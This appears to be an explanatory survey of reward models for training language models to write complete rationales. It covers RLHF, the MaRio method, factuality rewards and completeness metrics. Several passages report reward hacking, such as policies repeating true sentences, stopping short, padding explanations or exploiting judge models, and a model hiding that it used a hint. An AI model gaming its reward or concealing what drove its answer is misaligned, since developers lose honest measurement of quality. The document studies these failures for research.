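# Reward models for the completeness of explanations and other qualities that automatic metrics miss

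## What are rationales and reward models?

A rationale is a free-text explanation that a language model writes for its answer. Developers can train a model to write better rationales if they have a way to score them. A short program can score a simple quality such as lack of repetition. For qualities that a short program can't score, developers may train a second model, called a reward model, to produce the score.

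StrategyQA is a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected because their wording leaves out the steps needed to answer them. One of the questions is "Could someone in Tokyo take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art?" GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, answered no. Its rationale, printed as a sample in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), gives two facts: the museum is in New York City, and Tokyo is over 6,000 miles away. It doesn't mention that an ocean lies in between or that taxis keep to roads, which most readers fill in without noticing.

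Much earlier research on explanation dealt with extractive rationales, which *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) describes as a subset of the words in the input. An extractive rationale for the taxi question could highlight "Tokyo" and "taxi", but it could not mention New York, because the question doesn't. A free-text rationale can have any content, style and length, as *FRAME* (2022) points out. That freedom makes it useful for questions like this one, but also hard to score.

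### Explaining an answer and working one out

Language models also write text before they answer, called a chain of thought, which often makes the answer more accurate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes down the Pythagorean theorem, calculates that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm. If someone adds a false hint to the prompt that the sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The text still looks like a derivation, even though the answer came from the hint. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that are part of the computation from those that rationalise an answer the model had already reached.

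A rationale, by contrast, is for a reader, and text that is good for the model can be poor for the reader. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) took the reasoning that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote when answering questions about short factual passages. They had another model write summaries of it and after-the-fact explanations, added correct traces generated by an algorithm, and trained four small models on each type of text. Training on R1's raw reasoning gave the most accurate answers in three of the four models.

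They also asked 100 people, 25 for each type of text, to rate the texts out of five. Raw working-out scored lowest, at about 3.4, compared with about 4.3 for the explanations. For one item, participants rated whether the reasoning was free of major gaps or missing steps. The summaries, which the prompt limited to 100 words, scored 4.54, and the full text they condensed scored 3.33. A summary is unlikely to contain steps that its source lacks, so the ratings probably reflect how easily people could follow a text at least as much as its content.

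The same text can both help a model reach its answer and explain that answer. Ramnath and colleagues study self-rationalizing models, in which one model produces both the rationale and the answer. In their format the rationale comes first, so GPT-3's two facts about Tokyo and New York may have helped it reach "no". Those facts are a rationale because someone assesses them as an explanation. An explanation can be assessed separately for plausibility, the degree to which it makes sense to a reader, and faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what drove the model's answer.

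### Learning a score from pairs

People shown two explanations can usually pick the one they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good explanation. Reward models are trained on such choices. The standard method, which Lambert describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts with a language model and adds a small final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. The training data are pairs of texts written for the same prompt, with a label marking the one a judge chose. Training adjusts the model until the chosen texts tend to get the higher numbers.

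The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r_c$ for the score of the chosen text and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one. The predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen text is

$$P = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

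$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose a labeler compares GPT-3's taxi rationale with a version that adds a sentence about the Pacific, and picks the longer version. If the reward model scores the longer version 2.0 and the original 1.0, the gap is 1, which gives a predicted probability of 73% that the labeler prefers the longer version. Other gaps give the following probabilities.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted preference for the chosen text | Loss |
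|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order and almost zero for pairs that it already separates correctly by a wide margin, so training mostly corrects mistakes.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the labeler's choice as well as 2 and 1. A reward model trained this way ranks texts, and a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't mean that a rationale is good, let alone that it has no missing steps. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice. The labeler may have picked the longer taxi rationale for its extra step, its length or its smoother prose, and the loss is the same in all three cases. To train a reward model for one quality, developers need comparisons in which that quality determines the choice.

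Human choices are also noisy. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labelers to rank four to nine responses per prompt; nine responses yield 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings were in their training data with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other labelers with 70% accuracy. A reward model can thus predict a labeler's choices roughly as well as another labeler can, at least for overall preference between responses.

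### Training a policy against the score

Developers then train a model, called the policy, to earn a high score from the reward model. The policy receives a prompt and writes a text, the reward model scores the text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring texts become more probable. These steps repeat over many thousands of prompts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to language models early on, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) used it for summaries of Reddit posts. An alternative, best-of-N sampling, avoids the computation needed to train the policy. It draws N texts from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

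Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, the policy $\pi$ earns

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in score multiplies the odds of one taxi rationale against another by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty therefore lets small differences in score, including mistaken ones, dominate what the policy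 writes.

These mistakes matter because the reward model learned from a limited sample of texts, and training pushes the policy towards any text that scores well, even text unlike anything in that sample. According to Lambert, pushing too far can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. Raising the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

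Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimized policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose with drift, roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and then stalled or fell. In that experiment, the KL penalty limited how far the policy drifted. At a given drift, it led to a higher score from the learned reward model but no measurable gain in the gold score.

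How far is it safe to go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the number of comparisons $M$ behind the reward model. With a drift budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many labels extends it by the same small amount whether a developer starts with a thousand or a hundred thousand. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on $M$ closely fitted the best gold scores. However, the labels came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the experiments selected or reweighted texts from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so the law still needs to be tested with human labels and full training.

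Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that developers of reasoning models and software agents now often drop the KL penalty. Their rewards typically come from a mechanical check, such as whether the final answer is right, which is much less prone to over-optimization than a reward model. Developers who train on human feedback mostly keep the penalty.

### Reward models that write out a judgment

The reward models above output only a number. A generative reward model writes text, and the score is taken from that text. The simplest kind is an ordinary language model prompted to act as a judge. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt with instructions to compare two responses, briefly explain the comparison and only then give a verdict, ignoring the order and length of the responses. A developer can also prompt the judge to check for a particular quality, such as whether the taxi rationale skips a step,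 whereas a score-only model needs new labeled pairs to learn to do this.

Hybrid reward models write an assessment and then output a number. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues trained models to write a critique of a response and then predict a score from both. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, this raised accuracy over score-only versions by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. In the more recent *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), the model writes its own criteria, assesses each response against them and writes a mark out of ten. A numeric layer computes the final reward from the model's internal state just before the mark.

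In the comparisons in *Think Twice* (2025), models that write a critique before scoring do not consistently beat score-only models, and some small reasoning models do worse than even the weaker score-only ones. The critique is also a chain of thought, so Barez and colleagues' caution applies here too. A critique may mention a missing step without having affected the score.

A judge's agreement with a stronger judge on a fixed test set is weak evidence of how well it will hold up once a policy is optimized against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained score-only judges and judges that reason before scoring to imitate one large gold judge, then trained policies against them. Both kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed set of responses. But policies trained against the score-only judges earned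 ever higher scores from those judges while the gold judge marked them down. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned very high marks from the gold judge too, but they did so with a formula of writing that earned undeserved high marks both from it and from GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training.

### When there is no automatic score

For the taxi question, a program can compare "no" with the stored answer and count repeated phrases in the rationale, but neither check would detect that the rationale leaves out the ocean. Ramnath and colleagues observed in 2023 that factuality and completeness (roughly, including everything the explanation needs) had no "reliable automated rewards". When the quality they want has no automatic score, developers might train a reward model to supply one. They would need a signal to train it on, and a policy that learned to score higher would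 have to do so by writing better rationales.

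## How have rationales been trained for qualities that can be scored automatically?

Ramnath and colleagues pointed out that completeness has no reliable score, but their study was mostly about qualities that do have one. Their method, MaRio (Multi-Reward Rationalization), trains a small language model to write rationales that make sense, support the right answer and don't repeat themselves. The model they trained, T5-Large, has 0.7 billion parameters. In 2023, rationales of roughly human quality came mostly from models with at least 100 billion.

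A model as small as T5-Large needs examples to learn from, so Ramnath and colleagues sampled five rationales per training question from GPT-3, kept the ones that led GPT-3 to the right answer, and trained a copy of T5-Large to imitate them. They used this imitation model as the baseline for MaRio and as the reference model for the KL penalty.

### Training with control tokens

MaRio extends a method that Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in *Quark* (2022) to make models write less toxic or repetitive text. It works in a loop:

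1. The policy writes texts for the training prompts, and an automatic scorer gives each text a number.
2. A program sorts all the texts collected so far by score and divides them into bins, usually five, from worst to best.
3. Each bin has its own control token, an invented word that the program attaches to every text in that bin. The policy trains on texts from all the bins by ordinary next-word prediction, and so learns what kind of text goes with each token.
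4. The policy writes new texts with the top bin's token in its input. These join the collection, and the loop starts again.

After training, the user adds the top token to every prompt. Earlier models had used similar codes to set the style or content of a text, and the Decision Transformer had conditioned a model on a target reward. Lu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, sampling 25 continuations per prompt. The chance that at least one was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

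Because the bins depend on rank, the top token marks the best texts collected so far, which may still be poor. Ranking also makes it easy to use several rewards at once, since they don't need a common scale. In Classic MaRio, each rationale gets one token per reward, so the same text can have the top token for diversity and a low one for plausibility. Additive MaRio adds the rewards one by one, training the policy on the first for a while, then on the first two, and so on.

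The tokens for four rewards can be arranged in 24 orders. Ramnath and colleagues tried only two, one starting with the qualities the imitation model was best at and the other with those it was worst at. Starting with the strongest qualities worked better on three question sets and worse on the other two, which doesn't suggest a general rule.

### The four rewards

Write $Q$ for the question, $R$ for the rationale, $O$ for the right answer and $\hat{O}$ for the policy's answer.

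Plausibility comes from Vera, a model that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained in *Vera* to estimate whether a statement agrees with common sense:

$$\text{Plausibility}(R) = \text{Vera}(R), \quad \text{between 0 and 1.}$$

Vera was trained on about 7 million true and false statements generated by a program. From a multiple-choice question, for example, the program made one statement per option and labeled only the one with the right option as true. Vera is a trained reward model too, but its labels came from existing answer keys and databases, so nobody had to rate explanations. It is designed for statements that can be understood on their own, and encyclopedic facts, such as which city is the capital of Slovenia, are outside its intended scope. It is therefore not well suited to StrategyQA, where GPT-3's taxi rationale, for example, consists of two encyclopedic facts.

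Consistency uses two small models that predict the answer, one from the question alone and one from the question plus the rationale. The reward is the rise in the probability of the right answer:

$$\text{Consistency}(R) = P(O \mid Q, R) - P(O \mid Q).$$

If the first model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 for the taxi question and the second gives it 0.80, the rationale scores 0.25. A rationale can score highly without containing every step, as long as it makes the second model give the right answer a higher probability.

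Diversity needs no model at all. For sequences of two, three and four words, a program divides the number of different sequences by the total number, then multiplies the three fractions:

$$\text{Diversity}(R) = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{unique } n\text{-word sequences in } R}{\text{all } n\text{-word sequences in } R}.$$

Ignoring punctuation and capitals, the rationale "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." has 11 two-word sequences, of which 6 are different. The fractions of different two-, three- and four-word sequences are 6/11, 6/10 and 6/9, and multiplying them gives a score of about 0.22. Deleting the second sentence raises the score to 1. The taxi rationale scores 1 whether or not it mentions the ocean.

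Task correctness applies to the answer that follows the rationale. It is 1 if $\hat{O} = O$ and 0 otherwise, so it has two bins instead of five.

### What the training achieved

Ramnath and colleagues tested MaRio on StrategyQA and four multiple-choice datasets. QuaRel covers relationships between quantities such as speed and distance, OpenBookQA and QASC cover school science, and NumerSense covers numbers in everyday facts. For human preference, three annotators saw the question, the correct answer and the two rationales. The last column gives the share of questions for which most annotators accepted only the MaRio rationale. The MaRio figures are for the better version on each dataset, which was Additive on StrategyQA and Classic on the others.

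| Question set | Accuracy: imitation → MaRio | Plausibility: imitation → MaRio | People preferred only MaRio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6% → 65.1% | 0.33 → 0.39 | 83% |
| QuaRel | 77.0% → 79.9% | 0.71 → 0.77 | 75% |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7% → 66.1% | 0.53 → 0.55 | 71% |
| NumerSense | 46.2% → 55.3% | 0.60 → 0.63 | 67% |
| QASC | 58.6% → 60.2% | 0.44 → 0.47 | 67% |

The human preferences are the most convincing result, because the policy was trained on the same automatic scores used to evaluate it. Most of the score gains are also small. Ramnath and colleagues report statistical significance for the plausibility gain on four of the five sets, but for none of the accuracy gains. The comparison is also with a weak baseline, an imitation model that, when asked what can be used to navigate, wrote a sentence repeating the word "compass" dozens of times.

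How MaRio compares with larger models depends heavily on the question set. On QuaRel, it nearly matched GPT-3, with a plausibility of 0.77 against 0.78. On StrategyQA, GPT-3 scored 0.70 and MaRio 0.39, which is below 0.5, Vera's cutoff between incorrect and correct statements. FLAN-T5-Large, which is the same size as MaRio and was trained to follow instructions, scored 0.49 on StrategyQA without MaRio training, though it answered fewer questions correctly.

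Keeping the rewards separate gave a higher average score on all five datasets than multiplying them into a single number before sorting, a common way to combine rewards. Training on only one reward sometimes improved that quality more but could lower another. For example, training on plausibility alone raised plausibility on QuaRel to 0.81 but lowered diversity from 0.95 to 0.93.

The sample rationales also show how much the four rewards leave out. For an OpenBookQA question about what plant growth may cause, MaRio's rationale was "Plant growth may cause an uptick in the number of leaves." This joins the question to the right answer but explains nothing. All four rewards should still be high, because the rationale is plausible, contains no repetition and points to the correct option. The annotators might not have caught this either, since they judged plausibility, consistency and overall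 acceptability and weren't asked about missing content.

### Is a right answer enough?

A simpler approach is to reward right answers and hope that good rationales follow. Ramnath and colleagues tried this by repeatedly sampling rationales from T5-Large, discarding those that led to wrong answers, and training on the rest. Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, but the rationales mostly scored lower than MaRio's. On StrategyQA, their plausibility was 0.34, barely above the imitation model's.

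On OpenBookQA, the automatic scores, averaged on a common scale of 0 to 100, were almost the same for MaRio (68.6) and accuracy-only training (68.5). Yet most annotators preferred MaRio's rationale for 70% of the questions and the other model's for 23%. The gap was much narrower when they judged plausibility (50% to 33%) or consistency (48% to 37%). Annotators may have been responding to something that neither property covers, but the study doesn't identify it.

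One exception was QuaRel, where control-token training with accuracy as the only reward gave more accurate answers than MaRio (81.9% against 79.9%) and more consistent rationales, though the rationales were slightly less plausible and diverse. Training on accuracy alone can evidently improve some qualities of a rationale, but not reliably all of them.

More recent work on judges has found similar results. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares two ways of training a judge that writes out its reasons. One rewards only the right verdict. The other multiplies that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons match those given by people. With everything else equal, the judge also rewarded for its reasons gave better verdicts, scoring more than 7% higher on JudgeBench, a test of judges on difficult comparisons.

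### What went wrong with factual correctness

StrategyQA rationales depend on facts about subjects such as history and geography, which Vera doesn't cover, so Ramnath and colleagues tried to add a reward for factual correctness. They began with LOREN, an existing fact checker. It worked well, but every score needed a call to a web service, and MaRio has to score thousands of new rationales repeatedly during training.

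They replaced it with a reward that took fewer resources to compute. They asked FLAN-T5-XXL, a larger language model, whether a rationale was factually correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. The policy soon learned to repeat itself, since repeating a true statement is an easy way to write more true sentences. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it produced the rationale about the cat twice.

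Adding the diversity reward, which gives that rationale only 0.22, stopped the repetition, but the rationales were now incomplete. For the question "Would someone on Venus be unlikely to experience hypothermia?", the policy only defined hypothermia as a condition in which "the body is unable to produce enough heat". The rationale never mentions how hot Venus is, which is the reason for the answer.

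The Venus rationale largely meets the standards of both rewards, since it is roughly true and has a diversity score of 1. Another sentence could only have introduced an error or a repeated phrase, so stopping early was safe. Both rewards lower the score for bad content but not for missing content. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct argument for a completeness reward, because without one, rewarding accuracy and variety can lead a policy to say less.

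It is unclear how far the result generalises, because Ramnath and colleagues give examples of the failures but don't report how often they occurred. They also found repetitive rationales from FLAN-T5-XL, a larger model that hadn't been trained on these rewards, so repetition may be a tendency of this family of models that the factuality reward made worse.

### Why completeness had no usable score

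Ramnath and colleagues didn't include a completeness reward because existing metrics "require gold rationales which are not easily available" and "cannot score any alternate reasoning to the answer". A gold rationale is a reference explanation, normally written by a person, and the metrics measure how much of it the new text contains. Suppose the reference for the taxi question is that an ocean lies between Tokyo and New York. A rationale that no road connects the two cities would explain the answer just as well but score lower because it doesn't mention the ocean.

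The first problem is cost, but some datasets already include references. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2023), in *Reward Engineering for Generating Semi-structured Explanation*, used two such datasets, in which the explanations are small graphs made of links such as "social media causes connection". They trained a reward model on pairs in which the human reference counted as the better text and the policy's own output as the worse one, and added a second reward for similarity to the reference. With both rewards, the share of their largest policy's graphs that passed an automatic check for semantic correctness rose from 35% to 48%.

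Two assessors ranked the reference explanation against the outputs of two trained models. In 200 rankings, they put the reference first 87 times and last 75 times, and it came last more often than either model's output. The assessors agreed only slightly with each other. If people often like the reference least, a reward for resembling it will sometimes penalise better explanations.

In this study, reward hacking took the opposite form from the Venus case. With a weak KL penalty, the policy padded its graphs. One explanation about cosmetic surgery added that cosmetic surgery is a synonym of plastic surgery, and then added the reverse. A reward for completeness would have to avoid giving credit for this kind of material.

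Later work compares rationales with a reference less literally. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) uses a small model to score similarity in meaning, so a paraphrase of the reference can get the highest score, but a different and equally valid line of reasoning still may not.

### Did later work add more qualities?

Ramnath and colleagues hoped to extend MaRio to completeness, factuality and usefulness to people. Others added rewards, but for a while none was for completeness. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Small Language Models Help Large Language Models Reason Better?*, trained an 80-million-parameter model to write rationales for an 11-billion-parameter model to read. They rewarded eight qualities, including relevance, fluency and readability. The closest to completeness was "logicality", meaning that the reasoning is logical and can reach a final answer. Two of the scores came from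 word overlap, and the other six came from simple classifiers trained on 100 human-labeled examples.

Compared with imitation alone, the rewards changed the answers' scores for overlap with the right answer by half a percentage point or less on both question sets. Sampling several rationales and passing on the one with the highest quality score didn't help the larger model either. Because the classifiers were built from so few labels, it's hard to tell whether better rationales don't help or the classifiers didn't identify them.

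*CAVE* (Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), also by MaRio's first author, instead uses automatic checks to filter the training data. The task is to decide whether two documents have the same author, and every explanation must discuss the same eight features, such as punctuation and tone, with a verdict on each. A program can then check that no feature is missing and that the verdicts fit the final answer. This guarantees a kind of completeness, but only because the list of features is the same for every document pair. The checks don't test whether the content is right, so people had to judge that. In a sample of 150 document pairs, all three annotators found the discussion of a feature factually correct 85% of the time.

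Many later systems combine rewards in a similar way. *ReFIne* (2025) rewards reasoning models for a correct answer, a fixed set of sections and explicit references between them, all of which simple rules can check. *AffToM* (2026), on inferring the emotions of people in videos, combines five rewards, none of them for completeness. For two of these, a reward model with written criteria scores whether claims about the characters' mental states match a reference graph and whether the reasoning supports the answer.

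There has been more progress on rewarding factual correctness, which didn't work in MaRio. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that scores each sentence of a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The policy receives the average of these scores, plus a reward for the right answer. Averaging could discourage completeness. Suppose a rationale for the taxi question has two sentences that the evidence supports and a third saying that taxis can't cross an ocean, which is too obvious to appear in any document. The average is 0.67, but it would be 1 without the third sentence.

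*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both of MaRio's problems, though for long answers to factual questions rather than for rationales. The first was speed. The paper's checker splits an answer into separate claims and looks each one up on the web, and running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

The second was reward hacking. When they rewarded only precision, the share of claims that are true, the policy wrote shorter and less detailed answers, much like the Venus rationale. Rewarding detail as well led to a new trick. Asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed a large number of correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore has three parts. With $F$ true claims out of $T$,

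$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's}],$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights and the last term is 1 or 0. An answer with one claim and an answer with 50 can both be entirely true, but the logarithm is 0.69 for the first and 3.93 for the second. On six test sets, the share of false claims fell by 23 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more true ones. The reward has since become a standard point of comparison, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

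The logarithm counts true claims whether or not they are needed to answer the question. In an answer about the taxi, a fact about the museum's opening hours would raise it as much as the fact about the ocean. The judge should detect an answer that strays as far from the question as the one about Leon Wildes, but it may well miss the absence of a single fact in an otherwise good answer. Chen and colleagues say they couldn't simply measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, because it is too difficult to find all the facts relevant to a given question.

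## What does it mean for an explanation to be complete, and why do automatic metrics miss it?

GPT-3's taxi rationale gives just two facts, the museum's location and its distance from Tokyo. Whether anything is missing depends on what the rationale is for, and people can mean at least three different things by a "complete" explanation.

People who call an explanation complete may mean coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader needs to get from the question to the answer. For example, a rationale might say that someone can't take a taxi between two places because they are 6,000 miles apart. That distance would make the ride absurdly expensive, but the answer "no" only follows if an ocean lies in the way and taxis can't cross oceans. Strictly speaking, the rationale skips both steps, though most adults would say that nothing is missing.

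People may instead mean information completeness, which requires the text to contain all the facts relevant to the question. A rationale could say that the museum is in New York and that no road connects Tokyo to New York. That reasoning has no gap, but someone planning a trip would also want to hear about flights. A list of facts about Tokyo, New York, taxis and the Pacific could contain everything relevant without connecting it to the answer.

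Finally, an explanation can be complete as an account of the model's own decision, which is part of faithfulness. Suppose GPT-3 answered "no" only because the two places are far apart. Its two facts would then fully account for the decision, even though they don't mention the ocean. If it instead answered "no" because odd-sounding questions usually have that answer, the same two facts would leave out the actual reason. Adding the ocean would complete the reasoning for a reader, but the account of the decision would still be incomplete.

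### Complete for which reader?

Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, describes an ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything that bears on why something is so. Real explanations convey only a small part of it. The ideal text for the taxi question would include how the Pacific formed, how far a car can go on a tank of fuel, and why nobody has built a bridge. If completeness meant matching this text, no rationale would be complete.

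The opposite view is that a good explanation is whatever satisfies the person asking. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, discuss the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that a purely pragmatic account like this has no room for objectively relevant facts. Salmon suggested that Railton's ideal text could fill that gap. The two views are fairly compatible, because the ideal text contains the objectively relevant facts and the reader's interests determine which of them an actual explanation needs.

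In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, Miller concludes that people rarely if ever expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very large number. They also usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, so the causes they need to hear depend partly on the alternative they have in mind.

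If someone asks why a person in Tokyo can't take a taxi to the museum when a person in Brooklyn can, GPT-3's two facts are a full answer, because the difference between the two people is their location. But if someone asks why the person in Tokyo can take a plane and not a taxi, the distance is the same for both, and the whole answer is the missing facts about the ocean.

A completeness score therefore needs a particular question, reader and purpose. Without them, a scorer looking for missing steps can't tell whether the ocean is a missing step. The high ratings for short summaries in Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati's study suggest that simply rewarding more steps wouldn't work either.

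### When the explanation is an extract

Researchers do have a formula for completeness when the explanation is an extract, a set of words highlighted in the input. They delete the extract and check how much less confident the model becomes. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use the term comprehensiveness and define it as

$$\text{Comp} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without the extract})\bigr),$$

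where $x$ is the input and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. If a model is 95% sure that a movie review is positive, and 55% sure after the deletion, the extract scores 0.40. If the model is still 94% sure, the extract scores 0.01, probably because the rest of the review contains plenty of other evidence.

The formula can detect real omissions. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, and the human extract included only one. Deleting the extract from the comment hardly changed the model's prediction because the other attack was still there, so the extract scored 0.001.

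Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, turned the same idea into a training objective. With the extract masked, the model should be as uncertain as possible, which for a choice between two answers means giving each a probability of 50%. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

and trained the model to make it high. With 100 labeled examples per class, their full method raised the average score on five tasks from 62 to 66, although it combined this objective with several others. The objective also acts on the model's predictions and not directly on the choice of words. It teaches the model to depend on the highlighted words, so an extract can become more complete without changing at all.

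These formulas measure how completely an explanation accounts for the model's decision, which may differ from what people consider complete. The annotators of one movie review dataset were not asked to mark all the evidence, yet with the language model RoBERTa their extracts had the second-highest comprehensiveness of six datasets. A model's default answer can also distort the score. On a fact-checking dataset, extracts for claims that the text supports scored lower than extracts for claims that it refutes. Carton and colleagues divided each score by the drop in confidence from deleting the whole text, which evened out the scores, and they conclude that the difference came from the model's bias.

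None of this works for free text, because the formula depends on whatever an extract leaves out still being in the input, where it can affect the model. GPT-3's rationale adds "New York" and "6,000 miles", which aren't in the question and so can't be deleted from it. The ocean isn't in the question either. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that methods for extracts don't suit explanations that aren't part of the input. A developer could still test whether the rationale influenced the answer by removing the rationale from the prompt and checking whether the model changes its answer, but a rationale with a missing step could do as well on this test as a full one.

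### Similarity to a reference explanation

For free text, the most common automatic metrics have measured similarity to a reference explanation written by a person. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym gets some credit. BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings.

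A metric that counts shared words can give a false explanation a high score. Suppose the reference for the taxi question is "An ocean lies between Tokyo and New York." The false sentence "No ocean lies between Tokyo and New York" shares seven of its eight words with the reference. BERTScore and BLEURT should make fewer such mistakes, but Ramnath and colleagues' objection about alternative lines of reasoning still applies to them.

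The reference may also be incomplete. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta et al., 2022) examined 1,221 rationales from CoS-E, a widely used collection of human rationales for commonsense questions. It found that 88% added no background knowledge, and about half of those gave away the answer. For a question about where to find a cheap book, the answer is "discount store" and the human rationale is "discount shop retail shop". A model that wrote exactly this rationale would get a perfect similarity score.

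ECQA, a later collection of rationales for the same questions, has better references, which also explain why the other options are wrong. Annotators found background knowledge in 86% of a sample of 120 rationales. In a separate comparison, however, people chose a sentence that just combined the question with its answer over the ECQA rationale in 9% of cases, and rejected both in 14%.

Similarity to a reference explanation is an even worse guide to why the model gave its answer. Hase and colleagues describe a case where the reference argues for answer A but the model chose B. An explanation that argues for A will get a higher BLEU score than one that argues for B, even though an argument for A can't be why the model chose B.

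Researchers still use these scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures similarity to human explanations with BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU, because earlier researchers treated similarity as a sign of how plausible users will find an explanation. On one dataset, the best version of a system built on the model BART scored about 10.6 out of 100 on SacreBLEU. A score this low could mean that the explanations were poor, or that they were good but worded differently from the human ones.

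### Scoring the steps

Some metrics score each step of the reasoning separately. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, list nine types of reasoning error, one of which is a missing step: the reasoning lacks information required to produce the correct answer. ROSCOE is a suite of scores for such errors. For missing steps, it represents each sentence as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and searches the rationale for the best match to each step of a reference. With reference steps $r_i$ and rationale steps $h_j$, the score is

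$$\text{Missing Step} = \min_i \; \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(r_i, h_j)}{2}.$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The formula takes the minimum, so the reference step with the weakest match determines the score.

Suppose the reference for the taxi question has three steps: the museum's location, the distance and the ocean. GPT-3's rationale might match the first two with a cosine of 0.9 and the ocean with only 0.2, for a score of 0.60. Adding a sentence about the Pacific could raise the score to 0.95. The score reflects the omission only because the reference includes the ocean, and people who write references also skip what seems obvious. If the reference gave only the location and the distance, GPT-3's rationale would score 0.95 without the added sentence.

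Most of ROSCOE's scores don't need a reference, but without one they can only compare the rationale with the question or with itself. One score, Informativeness-Step, measures how closely the sentences of the problem and the steps of the rationale match each other. That's useful when the solution to a long math problem ignores one of the quantities. But for the taxi question, it would favor "Someone in Tokyo could not take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art," which matches the question almost word for word without explaining the answer.

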